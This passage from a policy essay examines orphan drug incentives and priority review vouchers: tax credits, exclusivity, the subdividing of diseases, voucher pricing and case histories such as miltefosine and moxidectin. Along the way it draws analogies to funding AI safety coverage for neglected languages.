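A disease in the most common group received about seven times as many designations as one in the rarest group. The gap widened as Japan and then the EU added their own incentives. After adjusting for the type of disease and other characteristics, Gamba and colleagues estimate that the difference in yearly designations between the two groups was 5.6 times larger in 2008–2016 than in 1983–1992.

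A difference in absolute numbers would widen even if every group had grown at the same rate. But between the 1990s and the years after the EU regulation, the chance that companies were ignoring a disease altogether fell by 35 percentage points more for the most common group of diseases than for the rarest.

The paper's theoretical model suggests why exclusivity might have this effect. In simplified form, a company's expected profit from a rare-disease drug is

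pMn(1 + z) − (1 − γ)I

where n is the number of patients, M is the net revenue from each, p is the chance of success and I is the investment. Exclusivity raises revenue by a proportion z, and a tax credit pays a share γ of the cost. Exclusivity is therefore worth pMnz, which grows with the number of patients. The credit is worth γI, however many patients there are.

Gamba and colleagues then fitted the full model to their data and compared a 20 percent boost to revenue with a 74.5 percent subsidy of costs, which produced the same total number of extra designations. The extra designations from the revenue boost went overwhelmingly to the most common diseases, while the subsidy produced more per disease in the two rarest groups. Gamba and colleagues recommend a shift toward push funding or incentives that vary with the rarity of the disease.

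The argument about exclusivity rests mostly on this simulation, because the historical data cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of incentive. The United States and Japan used both from the start, and other things changed over three decades, including knowledge of the human genome. Gamba and colleagues point out that the rarest diseases are more often genetic, so advances in genetics should have narrowed the gap rather than widened it.

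The European Commission reached a similar judgment in its 2020 evaluation of the EU regulation. In the passage that Gamba and colleagues quote, the Commission said the regulation's tools had not done enough to direct development toward the greatest unmet needs.

The invented languages from the first section show how this could happen with safety coverage. Coverage in language B would cost $1 million a year and bring in $0.4 million. A 50 percent tax credit would cut the developer's cost to $0.5 million, but the developer would still lose money and so wouldn't provide the coverage. A 20 percent boost to revenue would add only $80,000. Language C, with a tenth of the speakers, would be even further from profitable. A credit open to all languages would also pay the developer $0.5 million a year for language A, which it already covers.

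### Dividing diseases to qualify

By June 2003, the FDA had designated 1,228 orphan drugs. Yin found that 40 percent of them were for diseases missing from the original list, because companies had defined them as parts of known diseases. About 210 were for parts of diseases that were already rare, and 286 were for parts of more common diseases. Parkinson's disease, for example, is too common to qualify, but its late stages affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, and Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained orphan status for the drug Spheramine for those patients.

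Some subdivisions of a disease are medically justified, because a drug may work only in patients with a particular gene or only in severe cases. But a company may also seek approval for a small group merely to collect the tax credit, even though it expects the drug to work for everyone with the disease. Yin calls this practice balkanization. Once the drug is approved, doctors can also prescribe it "off-label", for uses the FDA has not approved.

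It has a cost for the company, which may not advertise the unapproved uses and so loses some sales. A company with a drug for a disease with N patients gains by subdividing it when

F/2 > (1 − λ)P(N − 200,000)

The left side is the tax credit, half of the development cost F. On the right, P is the price per patient and λ is the share of off-label revenue that the company keeps despite the advertising ban. (This is a rearrangement of Yin's profit condition, which assumes that drugs break even without the credit.)

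In a hypothetical example, a drug costs $100 million to develop and sells for $1,000 per patient, and the company keeps 60 percent of its off-label revenue. For a disease with 300,000 patients, subdividing would bring a $50 million credit and lose $40 million in sales, for a net gain of $10 million. For a disease with 400,000 patients, the lost sales would be $80 million, more than the credit. Balkanization should therefore be most common for diseases just above the threshold and pointless for those already below it.

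Yin found several signs of this pattern:

- When the six diseases mentioned earlier outgrew the threshold, trials for qualifying parts of them rose by 285 percent, while trials for the diseases as a whole fell.
- After the Act, trials for qualifying parts of diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients increased by 462 percent relative to diseases with more than 500,000.
- Doctors prescribed drugs approved for parts of common diseases 319 percent more often than other orphan drugs with equally small approved markets.
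- Drugs of this kind were 32 percent less likely to contain a new active ingredient.

The timing also fits. Trials for parts of common diseases began to increase in 1984, as soon as the threshold existed. Trials for parts of rare diseases, which there was no tax reason to subdivide, barely increased until 1990. By then, researchers had probably identified more genuine subtypes.

A simpler comparison of subdivision in rare and common diseases gave no statistically significant result, so the evidence for balkanization depends on the more specific tests. Combining these tests, Yin estimates that balkanization accounted for about 25 percent of the trials the Act generated. At least 10 percent were trials that companies would have run anyway under a broader label. The other 15 percent were new, but for drugs whose markets were large enough that they should not have needed help. Yin extrapolates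 that about 60 of the 240 orphan drugs then on the market resulted from balkanization, and that about 60 others were genuine improvements in targeting.

Medical science has since made it easier to divide diseases into subtypes. Bagley and colleagues report that 16 percent of orphan approvals from 2009 to 2015 were for groups of patients defined by a biomarker, such as a gene variant. Cancers are easy to divide because doctors can classify them by organ or by mutation, and the leukemia drug Gleevec has been approved for seven orphan uses. Critics use the term salami slicing for the practice of winning approval for one subtype after another, which can give a company a separate seven years of exclusivity for each. A reward paid per language would similarly tempt developers to count dialects separately.

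### Rewards for drugs that would have been made anyway

Bagley and colleagues argue that some of the conditions that justified the Act no longer hold. In the 1980s, a drug for few patients earned little revenue. By 2015, the median orphan drug in the United States cost almost $100,000 a year, nearly 20 times as much as the median for other drugs. A company that can foresee such prices may not need a subsidy. Kalydeco, for example, earned its maker $700 million in 2016, although it treats a mutation found in only 4 to 5 percent of people with cystic fibrosis, perhaps 1,500 Americans.

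Orphan drugs also face little competition after their legal protection ends, because a small market attracts few generic manufacturers. Among drugs approved between 1984 and 2011, 27 percent of orphan drugs had a generic competitor, compared with 50 percent of other drugs. Orphan drug trials also have about a third as many participants on average. If a company would have had a monopoly and made a profit anyway, the exclusivity has no effect and the tax credit spends public money on a drug that didn't need it.

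The credit has cost more than expected. When Yin wrote in 2006, official projections put its cost at nearly $1 billion over the following ten years. The US Treasury estimated that companies claimed $2.3 billion in 2017 alone.

Drugs already on sale for a common disease are the clearest candidates for an unnecessary reward, since their makers have paid for the most expensive part of development. Of the 489 orphan drugs approved by the end of 2017, 68 had first won approval for a more common condition. Bagley and colleagues propose testing whether the later approval did any good by tracking use of the drug among patients with the rare disease. Use should rise after the approval if the new trial taught doctors something, and stay flat if they were already prescribing the drug or saw no reason to start.

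They applied the test to Humira, an arthritis drug that was then the best-selling drug in the United States, using the claims records of one large insurer. After the FDA approved it for a form of childhood arthritis and for pediatric Crohn's disease, spending on patients with those conditions hardly changed. But when Humira was approved under the same rules for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, yearly spending on patients with that disease rose from $1.75 million to more than $10 million.

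The test has weaknesses. Spending could also be flat because the company wrongly expected more patients, or because insurers refused to pay. Bagley and colleagues do not estimate what share of all orphan drugs would have existed without the Act, though they accept that there would have been fewer. High prices are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the drugs with famous revenues are the ones that succeeded, and a company deciding whether to start a trial must also consider the failures.

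Regulators cannot see what a company expected when it decided whether to develop a drug. Bagley and colleagues therefore suggest paying first and recovering the money later if sales exceed a limit. Japan already requires companies to repay research subsidies when a drug's annual sales pass 100 million yen. EU law allows regulators to shorten exclusivity from ten years to six for a very profitable drug, but they had never done so when the paper appeared. Bagley and colleagues consider tax credits easier to take back than exclusivity, because generic manufacturers need to know years ahead when they may enter a market. A funder of safety coverage could likewise ask for its money back if a neglected language became profitable, provided that developers reported revenue by language.

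### The tax credit cut

Congress halved the credit in its 2017 tax law, after the House voted to abolish it. Legislators expected to save about $32.5 billion over ten years, according to Center Forward's *Orphan Drugs* (2018). If the credit was a major reason for developing these drugs, the cut should have reduced the number in development.

Predictions at the time differed widely. In BioCentury's *Not so bad*, drug developers and policy scholars expected little effect on investment, because companies could still charge high prices and had other incentives. A worried commentary in MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketers, cited a 2015 estimate that abolishing the credit completely would reduce both investment and new treatments by 33 percent.

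The evidence since then is slight. A master's thesis by Yang (2022), *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, applied the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Yin to the number of drugs in development. The number fell relative to the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With a small sample and only a few years of data, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline, and drug development takes so long that many projects of that period began under the old credit. The result supports neither the claim that the credit was useless nor the larger predictions of harm.

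### The case for the Act

Supporters of the Act point first to the number of drugs. The FDA approved 274 orphan drugs from 2006 to 2015, compared with ten in the decade before 1983. About half of all orphan drugs were the first of their kind, a much higher share than for other drugs. Tim Coté, who ran the FDA's orphan drug office, told The Scientist in 2008 that "many drugs never would have been developed" without the incentives. Yin's estimates partly support this, since three-quarters of the trials attributed to the Act were for real rare diseases or genuine subtypes.

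The number of patients who benefited is harder to estimate. Rare diseases together affect 25 to 30 million Americans, but most orphan drugs treat few of them. In the insurance records that Bagley and colleagues used, the average orphan drug had about 1,550 patients a year between 2006 and 2016, and the median had 12. These records come from one insurer and omit drugs given in hospitals, so the true numbers are higher. Some orphan drugs have been life-changing for people with cystic fibrosis or Gaucher disease, a severe enzyme disorder.

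The industry group California Life Sciences argues instead that the incentives should be stronger, because more than 95 percent of rare diseases still have no approved treatment. The figure shows how much need remains, but also how little four decades of uniform rewards have done for the diseases with the fewest patients.

Even some critics would keep most of the Act. The review *The US Orphan Drug Act* counts at least 14 discontinued products that companies revived as orphan drugs, and describes some uses of the law as commercial and ethical abuses. It would still keep the seven years of exclusivity, but it also recommends price regulation and repayment of subsidies for profitable drugs.

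### The 2026 amendment

For several years, courts and the FDA disagreed about what the exclusivity covers. The dispute began with amifampridine, which doctors had prescribed off-label for about 30 years for rare neuromuscular diseases, including Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome. Two companies then ran formal trials of it. Bagley and colleagues report that after the drug received orphan approval in Europe, its price there rose from $1,600 to $60,000 a year.

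Catalyst Pharmaceuticals won approval and exclusivity for Firdapse in adults with Lambert-Eaton syndrome. The FDA then approved another company's version of the drug, Ruzurgi, for patients aged 6 to 17. Catalyst sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that Catalyst's exclusivity covered the whole disease, including in children. The FDA set aside Ruzurgi's approval but continued to apply its narrower reading of exclusivity to every other drug. A district court rejected that reading again in February 2025, in a case about two seizure drugs (Cooley, *Better Late Than Never?*, 2026).

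Congress settled the matter in the FDA's favor on February 3, 2026, in a spending law that also renewed the priority review vouchers for rare pediatric diseases. Exclusivity had blocked the same drug for the "same disease or condition", but now blocks it only for the "same approved use or indication" within that disease. According to *FDA's Getting its Fix* (Koblitz, 2026), the change also applies to drugs approved earlier, so the FDA will have to review every active exclusivity to establish what it still covers.

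The amendment removes one reason to test a drug narrowly. Under the appeals court's reading, a company could run a trial in adults alone and still keep competitors with the same drug away from every patient with the disease. Protection now extends only as far as the approval, so a company that wants it for the whole disease has to test the drug more widely. The amendment also means that children with Lambert-Eaton could again have a second supplier.

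But the amendment also lets companies earn more rewards from one disease. Several companies can each obtain exclusivity for the same drug in different groups of patients, and a single company can seek another seven years for each additional use. Cooley, a law firm that advises drug companies, expects more awards within the same disease and predicts that the FDA will favor more specific labels. The FDA had already been applying the narrow reading to almost every drug, so the practical change may be modest, and it will take years to show up in approvals.

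The balkanization of common diseases that Yin measured is a separate matter. A company must meet the 200,000-patient test when it applies for designation, which entitles it to the tax credit, and Congress did not change the designation rules. The 2017 tax law probably did more to discourage balkanization. With a 25 percent credit, the company in the invented example would receive $25 million in tax credits for subdividing a disease of 300,000 patients but lose $40 million in sales, so it would seek approval for the whole disease.

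## Priority review vouchers for neglected diseases

The Orphan Drug Act's rewards do little for diseases whose patients cannot pay, because neither exclusivity nor a tax credit creates paying customers. In 2006, David Ridley, an economist at Duke University, and two colleagues proposed rewarding companies with a priority review voucher, whose value comes from its use on a different drug. Congress adopted the idea for tropical diseases in 2007. It added rare diseases of children in 2012 and treatments for emergencies such as bioterror attacks in 2016.

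### How a voucher works

A company earns a priority review voucher when the FDA approves its drug or vaccine for a disease on an official list, which includes malaria, tuberculosis, cholera and Zika. The product must contain an active ingredient that the FDA has not approved before, though other countries may have approved it long ago. The company can then submit the voucher with an application for any other drug, and the FDA aims to finish that review in 6 months instead of the usual 10.

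A voucher speeds up the FDA's review of a drug but does not guarantee approval. *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development* (Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Novartis, which earned the first voucher in 2009 for the malaria drug Coartem. Novartis used it on canakinumab, an anti-inflammatory drug, and the FDA rejected the application.

A company may also sell its voucher, and since 2014 buyers have been able to resell it any number of times. Small companies and nonprofits usually sell because they rarely have a drug that could become a best-seller, while large companies mostly keep theirs. Whoever uses the voucher pays the FDA an extra fee, about $1.5 million in 2023.

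A voucher adds the same amount to a company's reward however few or poor the patients are. In the terms of Gamba and colleagues' model of orphan drugs, expected profit becomes

p(Mn + V) − I

where p is the chance of success, M is the net revenue from each patient, n is the number of patients, V is the value of the voucher and I is the investment. If patients can pay nothing, the drug is worth developing only when pV is greater than I.

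Awarding the voucher at approval favors drugs that are nearly finished. Aerts and colleagues cite an estimate that 11.8 percent of drugs entering clinical trials eventually win approval. At that rate, a $100 million voucher is worth about $12 million to a company about to begin trials, and less after accounting for the years of waiting. The same voucher is worth nearly the full $100 million to a company that has bought a proven drug and only has to apply for approval.

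### What determines the price

Selling a drug four months earlier is worth a lot only if the drug sells extremely well. In 2016, Gilead paid $290 million for a voucher that it used on the HIV drug Biktarvy. By 2022, Biktarvy brought in $10.4 billion a year, or about $3.5 billion every four months, according to *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (Gosnell, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

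The gain to the company is much smaller than four months of revenue, because most of the sales would have happened anyway, only later. Ridley, Martín Lasanta and colleagues (2024), in *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development*, estimated what a similar voucher would be worth in the European Union, where it would save about six months. In simplified form, they calculated the present value of a drug's sales as

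S = Σ (1 + B)Nₜ / (1 + i)^(t + d)

Here Nₜ is net sales in the t-th quarter after launch, d is the number of quarters before launch, and i is the cost of capital, 2.5 percent a quarter. B is the advantage of launching ahead of rivals, 3.6 percent for each quarter gained. A voucher reduces d and raises B. If generic versions arrive on the same date regardless, the voucher also gives the company extra quarters of sales. The voucher's value is the resulting increase in S.

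For ten drugs that had used American vouchers, the result ranged from €13 million for a diabetes drug to €411 million for Biktarvy, with a median of €98 million. These figures also show why the price falls as the number of vouchers grows. If the ten drugs were the only possible uses, a single voucher would sell for at least €307 million, because it would be worth that much to the maker of the drug ranked second. With five vouchers for sale, the price would be around €100 million, and with eight, only about €53 million.

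American prices have moved in a similar way. The first voucher sold for $67.5 million in 2014, and the price soon peaked at about $350 million. By 2018 it had dropped to $81 million, according to Olliaro, Kuesel and colleagues (2018), in *Creative use of the priority review voucher by public and not-for-profit actors*. The FDA had issued 23 vouchers by then, only seven of them for tropical diseases. By extending the program to children's diseases, Congress had therefore reduced the reward for tropical ones. Olliaro and colleagues think a voucher is too weak an incentive for tropical drug development if it is worth less than $100 million.

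### Whether vouchers led to new research

Researchers have reached different answers about whether vouchers increased drug development, partly because they counted different stages of it. *Association of the Priority Review Voucher With Neglected Tropical Disease Drug and Vaccine Development* (Jain, Hwang and Franklin, 2017) counted new drugs and vaccines for neglected tropical diseases that entered phase 1, the first trials in humans. There were 32 between 2000 and 2007 and 34 between 2008 and 2014. Phase 1 trials of all kinds grew faster, so the share for neglected tropical diseases fell from 1.9 to 1.5 percent. The falling share does not prove that vouchers failed, since a boom in cancer research would have the same effect, but the count also barely changed.

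In *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development for tropical diseases?*, three FDA employees found a clear increase in new development programs for these diseases (Kerr, Henry and Miller, 2018). They used a commercial database that also covers laboratory and animal research. For tropical diseases with more than 10 million cases a year, companies started an average of 21 development programs a year from 2000 to 2006 and 53 a year from 2007 to 2016. For less common tropical diseases, the average rose from 2 to 12. Malaria and tuberculosis accounted for two-thirds of the 523 programs that began after Congress created the voucher.

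New programs for other infectious diseases increased too. After allowing for this, Kerr and colleagues still found a statistically significant rise for the less common tropical diseases, but the result for malaria and tuberculosis was only marginally significant. They hesitated to credit the voucher with the rise, partly because they were not fully confident in their statistical model. The number of new programs jumped in 2009, when the FDA awarded the first voucher, and in 2016, after several vouchers had sold for hundreds of millions of dollars. But it also jumped in 2013, for which they had no good explanation.

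Aerts and colleagues looked at later and more expensive trials. They collected 13,803 phase 2 and phase 3 trials from 2005 to 2019 and used a triple-difference design, which combines three comparisons:

- The first is between the years before and after a disease became eligible for vouchers.
- The second is between eligible diseases and four major diseases of rich countries (heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke), to remove general growth in research.
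- The third is between the US trial registry, which companies had to use to qualify for a voucher, and registries elsewhere, to remove worldwide changes in interest in tropical diseases.

If vouchers worked, the US registry should have shown a larger increase in trials for eligible diseases, relative to other diseases, than registries elsewhere. The estimated effect was 0.41 extra trials per disease per year, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Aerts and colleagues found no delayed effect either. Their table of delayed effects contains impossible p-values (above 1), but the error seems to affect only the negative estimates and does not change the conclusion.

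This evidence against vouchers is weaker than it may sound. The margin of error runs from about 0.4 fewer trials per disease per year to 1.2 more. The US registry listed only 1,029 trials for the eligible diseases over the 15 years, or roughly three per disease per year, so the study could have missed an increase of a third. The study also had only two years of pre-policy data for most diseases.

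The three results would be compatible if vouchers encouraged companies to start cheap early projects but rarely to pay for large trials. Kerr and colleagues found that 85 percent of the programs they counted had failed or were still in preclinical research. Aerts and colleagues put the cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $2.6 billion, many times the price of any voucher. Other funders may also explain part of the increase, since the Gates Foundation expanded its spending in the same years and neither study controlled for it. Gosnell and colleagues conclude that a large, consistent effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

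A voucher can still influence whether a company continues developing a particular drug. Gosnell and colleagues retell an account from an unnamed source at Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, about the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline. After phase 2 trials, some in the company wanted to drop it for more lucrative projects, and its supporters argued for keeping it partly because of the expected value of a voucher. Bedaquiline is now a standard treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, with about 800,000 courses delivered. However, it also had funding from the Gates Foundation and the US government, so the voucher was only one reason to continue.

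### The 14 tropical vouchers

The FDA awarded 14 vouchers for tropical diseases between 2007 and 2024. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) traces the history of each product before it earned a voucher and what happened to the voucher afterward.

| Product | Disease | US approval | In use earlier in an affected country | What happened to the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
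| Coartem | Malaria | 2009 | Yes | Novartis used it |
| Bedaquiline | Tuberculosis | 2012 | No | Janssen used it |
| Miltefosine | Leishmaniasis | 2014 | Yes | Gilead bought it for $125 million |
| Vaxchora (vaccine) | Cholera | 2016 | No | Gilead bought it for $290 million |
| Benznidazole | Chagas disease | 2017 | Yes | Novo Nordisk bought it, price undisclosed |
| Moxidectin | River blindness | 2018 | No | Novo Nordisk bought it, price undisclosed |
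| Tafenoquine | Malaria | 2018 | No | GlaxoSmithKline's HIV company used it |
| Triclabendazole | Liver fluke | 2019 | Yes | Novartis used it |
| Dengvaxia (vaccine) | Dengue | 2019 | Yes | Sanofi kept it |
| Pretomanid | Tuberculosis | 2019 | No | An undisclosed buyer paid $105 million |
| Ervebo (vaccine) | Ebola | 2019 | No | Merck used it after paying its partner $60 million |
| Nifurtimox | Chagas disease | 2020 | Yes | Unknown |
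| Fexinidazole | Sleeping sickness | 2021 | Yes | Sanofi kept it |
| Ixchiq (vaccine) | Chikungunya | 2023 | No | Novartis bought it for $103 million |

Seven of the 14 products were already in use in a country where the disease is common. Doctors in Latin America had prescribed benznidazole and nifurtimox for more than 40 years. The median lag between first use in an affected country and FDA approval was 9.7 years, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 8.7). That figure can only apply to the seven products already in use, since the others had no clear record of earlier use.

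Some of the remaining seven were not new either. Vaxchora is a reformulation of a cholera vaccine sold in Europe in the 1990s. Its maker developed it for Western travelers, and other oral cholera vaccines were already protecting people in poor countries. Moxidectin had been a veterinary drug for decades, but its use in humans was new and required full clinical trials.

The oldest drugs existed before the voucher did, so companies did not develop them to earn one. At most, the voucher paid for bringing them to American patients, and even that did not always help many people. About 300,000 people in the United States have the parasite that causes Chagas disease, but after the FDA approved benznidazole, the number of patients who obtained it rose from fewer than 5 a month to 13 a month.

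Gosnell and colleagues think this kind of gaming is unlikely to continue, because companies have probably run out of old drugs to register. AI developers offered a voucher-like credit would start with a similar stock of finished work, in the languages they already cover.

### Miltefosine

Leishmaniasis is a parasitic disease spread by sandflies, and its visceral form, which is fatal without treatment, kills 20,000 to 30,000 people a year. Miltefosine, the only oral drug for it, began in the 1980s as a possible cancer treatment. In 1995, the World Health Organization's tropical disease research program (TDR) joined the drug company Asta Medica to develop the drug for leishmaniasis, contributing money and expertise. In the main trial in India, which enrolled 398 adults, miltefosine cured 94 percent of those who received it. India approved it in 2002.

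The partners had also agreed on access, according to *Why miltefosine—a life-saving drug for leishmaniasis—is unavailable to people* (Sunyoto, Potet and Boelaert, 2018). The company could set its own price in private pharmacies but had to supply public health programs in developing countries at production cost plus a modest markup. Negotiations over that price took years. Meanwhile, Indian pharmacies charged $150 to $200 for a course of treatment, although an economic analysis had concluded that a course should cost no more than $50 to $60 to be useful in public health.

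The public price was eventually about $54 to $64 for large orders, but it later rose again. For a time, the owner also required buyers to order at least 200,000 capsules, enough for about 3,500 patients, which was too many for countries such as Nepal. Bangladesh's program chose a cheaper local version, and tests later showed its capsules did not contain the drug.

Several changes of ownership weakened the agreement further, because WHO could not enforce it against Asta Medica's successors. *Antiparasitic Drugs in the United States* (Shahriar and Alpern, 2020) traces the spending on miltefosine from 2008, when the Canadian company Paladin Labs bought the rights for $8.5 million. Paladin spent roughly $10 million more on getting the drug approved in the United States. Endo then bought Paladin but was unwilling to pay the more than $100 million that Paladin wanted for the drug. Paladin's chief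 executive therefore took it into a new company, Knight Therapeutics, in February 2014.

The FDA approved miltefosine the next month, largely based on existing studies, and gave Knight a voucher. In November, Knight sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million, nearly seven times what Paladin had spent on the rights and the application together. Gosnell and colleagues believe all the proceeds went to Knight's shareholders.

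The law did not require Knight to do anything for patients in return for the voucher, or to sell the drug promptly in the United States. Miltefosine did not go on sale there until April 2016, at a list price of about $57,600 a course. Doshi questioned the award in *US incentive scheme for neglected diseases* (2014), months before Knight sold the voucher. After the sale, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a nonprofit drug developer, and Doctors Without Borders urged the companies to guarantee access to the drug (DNDi, *Patient access to miltefosine in developing countries not secure*, 2014). They asked Knight to sell it at cost and keep it registered wherever the disease is common.

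Four years later, Sunyoto and colleagues could find no improvement in price or supply from the voucher. Knight was quoting public and nonprofit buyers $120 to $160 a course. *The global procurement landscape of leishmaniasis medicines* (2021) reports that the price was three times that in the original agreement and that Knight was still the only quality-assured supplier. Several South American countries once approved miltefosine, but it is no longer registered in any of them, according to the review *Cutaneous leishmaniasis* (2026).

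Ridley, who helped invent priority review vouchers, described this one as wasted in an interview with Gosnell and colleagues. He could think of no other case in which most of the value went to the company rather than to patients. But a securities filing shows that the maker of Vaxchora also distributed all $290 million from its voucher to shareholders.

### Moxidectin

River blindness is caused by parasitic worms that blackflies spread, and more than 99 percent of infected people live in 31 African countries. Health programs treat whole communities with donated ivermectin, which kills the worms' larvae but has to be given repeatedly for years. TDR identified moxidectin as a possible improvement. In trials, it left fewer larvae in the skin than ivermectin did and kept their numbers low for longer, which should reduce both symptoms and transmission.

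TDR's commercial partner withdrew in 2011, before anyone had applied for approval of moxidectin. A small Australian nonprofit, Medicines Development for Global Health, took over. It raised $13 million from the Global Health Investment Fund, which expected repayment from the sale of a future voucher. The nonprofit used the money to finish the manufacturing work and studies and write the application. The FDA approved the drug in June 2018, and the nonprofit sold the voucher to Novo Nordisk the next year.

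This case is the best evidence that a voucher can lead to additional work. The investors put money into an unfinished drug because they expected the voucher, and the drug's patients could never have repaid them. The main account comes from Olliaro and colleagues, who worked for TDR and the nonprofit, but the investment is easy to verify. The voucher paid for only the last part of the work, though. TDR and the nonprofit each contributed about $15 million, and the departed partner had probably spent more than $20 million.

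The nonprofit had promised to spend its share of the proceeds on access and further research. This was harder than expected because WHO required extensive additional trials before it would prequalify the drug, and most international aid buyers rely on prequalification as a quality check. After repaying the investors, the nonprofit used voucher money to help pay for those trials and had too little left to subsidize wide distribution. Gosnell and colleagues found that no treatments had been shipped as of 2023.

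Patients have since begun to receive moxidectin. The review *Onchocerciasis overview* (2026) reports a first community-wide campaign in Ghana, though regulators have yet to approve the drug for children under 12. *Identification of a moxidectin dose for 4- to 11-year-old children* (2025) describes a study meant to support that approval. Campaigns that exclude young children will leave some of the infection in place. The voucher helped get the drug approved, but the drug took years after approval to reach the people it was meant for.

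### Whether to reform or repeal the tropical voucher

Ridley and colleagues want the European Union to adopt its own voucher. They credit the American program with attracting investment in moxidectin, giving Janssen a commercial reason to continue with bedaquiline, and financing access to benznidazole. The sponsors of benznidazole had agreed to spend half their voucher profits on charitable work, including affordable treatment. Together, a European voucher worth about €100 million and an American one worth about $100 million might interest investors again.

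The voucher also appeals to legislators because it needs no budget. Writing as industry executives, Berman and Radhakrishna argue in *The Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher* (2017) that it costs society little. The voucher user's fee is supposed to cover the FDA's extra work, and patients who need the second drug get it sooner. Ridley largely agrees in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (2017), but points out that the FDA cannot easily hire reviewers each time somebody redeems a voucher, so other work may have to wait.

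Piero Olliaro, who had praised the voucher's use for moxidectin, later joined Els Torreele in opposing the European plan. In *The priority review voucher*, Olliaro and Torreele (2024) still count moxidectin as a success, along with fexinidazole and the two tuberculosis drugs. But they think DNDi would have developed fexinidazole anyway, and that high prices kept the tuberculosis drugs from many patients. They also think the program gives companies a lot in return for little public health benefit.

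They also object that the reward for a malaria drug depends on high prices for some other medicine, because a voucher is most valuable to a company with an expensive best-seller. The FDA already gives faster reviews to drugs that offer a major medical advance, and a voucher gives the same speed to drugs that don't meet that standard. They argue that American taxpayers and patients everywhere pay for this through longer monopoly pricing.

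A voucher does not extend a patent, and Ridley and colleagues note that it may shorten a drug's period of exclusivity in some cases. If the patent expires on a fixed date, earlier approval gives the company extra months of sales at full price, but patients would otherwise not have had the drug during those months. Whether they gain depends on how much better the drug is than existing treatments, and the improvement is often modest for a drug that the FDA would have put through standard review.

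Both sides agree that the law should require more of companies that receive vouchers. Ridley and colleagues would exclude drugs whose main ingredient a major regulator had approved more than two years earlier. This would rule out cases like miltefosine and, by reducing the number of vouchers, raise the value of those still awarded. They would also require each company to submit a plan for pricing, manufacturing and target markets, which the regulator would publish if it granted a voucher. Goh and colleagues would prefer to repeal the tropical program. If Congress keeps it, they suggest requiring companies to make commitments, such as registering the drug in affected countries and pricing it affordably, in order to receive or use a voucher.

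A published plan might not be enough. Miltefosine had a written access agreement from the start, but it failed because nobody could hold later owners to it. Shahriar and Alpern suggest withholding the voucher until the drug is available at a fair price, so that the regulator keeps some power over the company. But the money would then arrive later, and a nonprofit that borrows against a future voucher, as moxidectin's sponsor did, would have to pay its investors for the longer wait.

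### Vouchers for rare diseases of children

Drugs for rare childhood diseases have different economics. Like other orphan drugs, they can sell for very high prices in rich countries, and children may take them for life. A voucher therefore adds to sales that may already be profitable, so it is more likely to change a company's decision, but also more likely to reward a drug the company would have developed anyway.

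The evidence that vouchers have an effect is somewhat better for rare pediatric diseases than for tropical diseases. Gosnell and colleagues summarize a 2019 analysis by Hwang and colleagues, who found that the voucher made drugs for rare pediatric diseases more likely to advance from phase 1 to phase 2 trials. The evidence for a similar effect from phase 2 to phase 3 was weaker, at about 90 percent confidence. Bias in favor of vouchers is an unlikely explanation, because one of the researchers, Aaron Kesselheim, was a prominent critic of the tropical voucher and co-wrote *Priority without progress*. But a drug that advances to the next phase may still fail, and the analysis does not establish that more children received effective treatments.

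Congress let the pediatric program lapse in December 2024, then revived it in February 2026 to run until 2029. Investors had long worried about such an interruption, though in 2017 Ridley thought renewal was likely because the program was popular in Congress. The uncertainty weakens the incentive, because a company that starts developing a drug now may not finish before the program expires again.

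Voucher prices are now well above the roughly $100 million typical for several years. RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* reports that Denali Therapeutics agreed to sell a pediatric voucher for that amount. Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell one that the FDA granted in September 2026 for $190 million, although it owes about half of the net proceeds to the former owners of a business connected with the drug. The gap in the program may have raised prices by making vouchers scarcer. If so, prices should eventually fall now that the program has been revived.

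Everson (2026), in *A rare opportunity*, reports that investment in companies working on rare diseases has increased since the renewal. Supporters would expect this, but many other things affect biotechnology investment, and less than a year has passed. The lapse could provide better evidence. If the voucher affects companies' decisions, they should have started or advanced fewer pediatric projects in 2025 than in similar fields without vouchers, unless they were confident that Congress would bring the voucher back.

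### The national priority voucher

In 2025, then-FDA commissioner Marty Makary created another kind of voucher without a new law. The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher speeds up the review of the chosen drug itself, and the company cannot sell the voucher or transfer it to another product. The FDA selected drugs that fitted five national priorities, met with their developers more often and had a council of specialists review the applications. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA awarded 22 of these vouchers.

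The reviews could be extremely fast. The FDA approved Revolution Medicines' pancreatic cancer drug Rasonque one month after the company completed its application, as Wu (2026) reports in *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA*. Patients had good reason to welcome that, but analysts expected the drug to be highly lucrative, so its maker hardly needed an extra reason to develop it. The original scheme was meant to use profitable drugs to pay for work on unprofitable ones, which this voucher does not do.

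Experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose winners under its national priority voucher program and whether the program helped the wider industry, according to *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026). A company working on a listed tropical disease knows in advance what it must achieve to earn a voucher, whereas awards under the national program depended on officials judging a drug to be a priority. Such discretion lets an agency respond to new needs, but it also makes favoritism harder to rule out and gives companies little basis for planning.

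The program also depended heavily on one official, Makary. The FDA has awarded no new national priority vouchers since he left in May 2026. In November, several trade publications, including pharmaphorum in *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026), reported that the agency had shelved the program or might abandon it. The US health department says the pilot is continuing.

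## The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment pays a manufacturer only when countries buy its product, whereas a company can earn a priority review voucher without supplying any patients. Donors promise to subsidize the first purchases, and the manufacturer promises to keep selling at a low price after the subsidy runs out. In 2007, the Gates Foundation and five governments (Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia) pledged $1.5 billion for the first such commitment.

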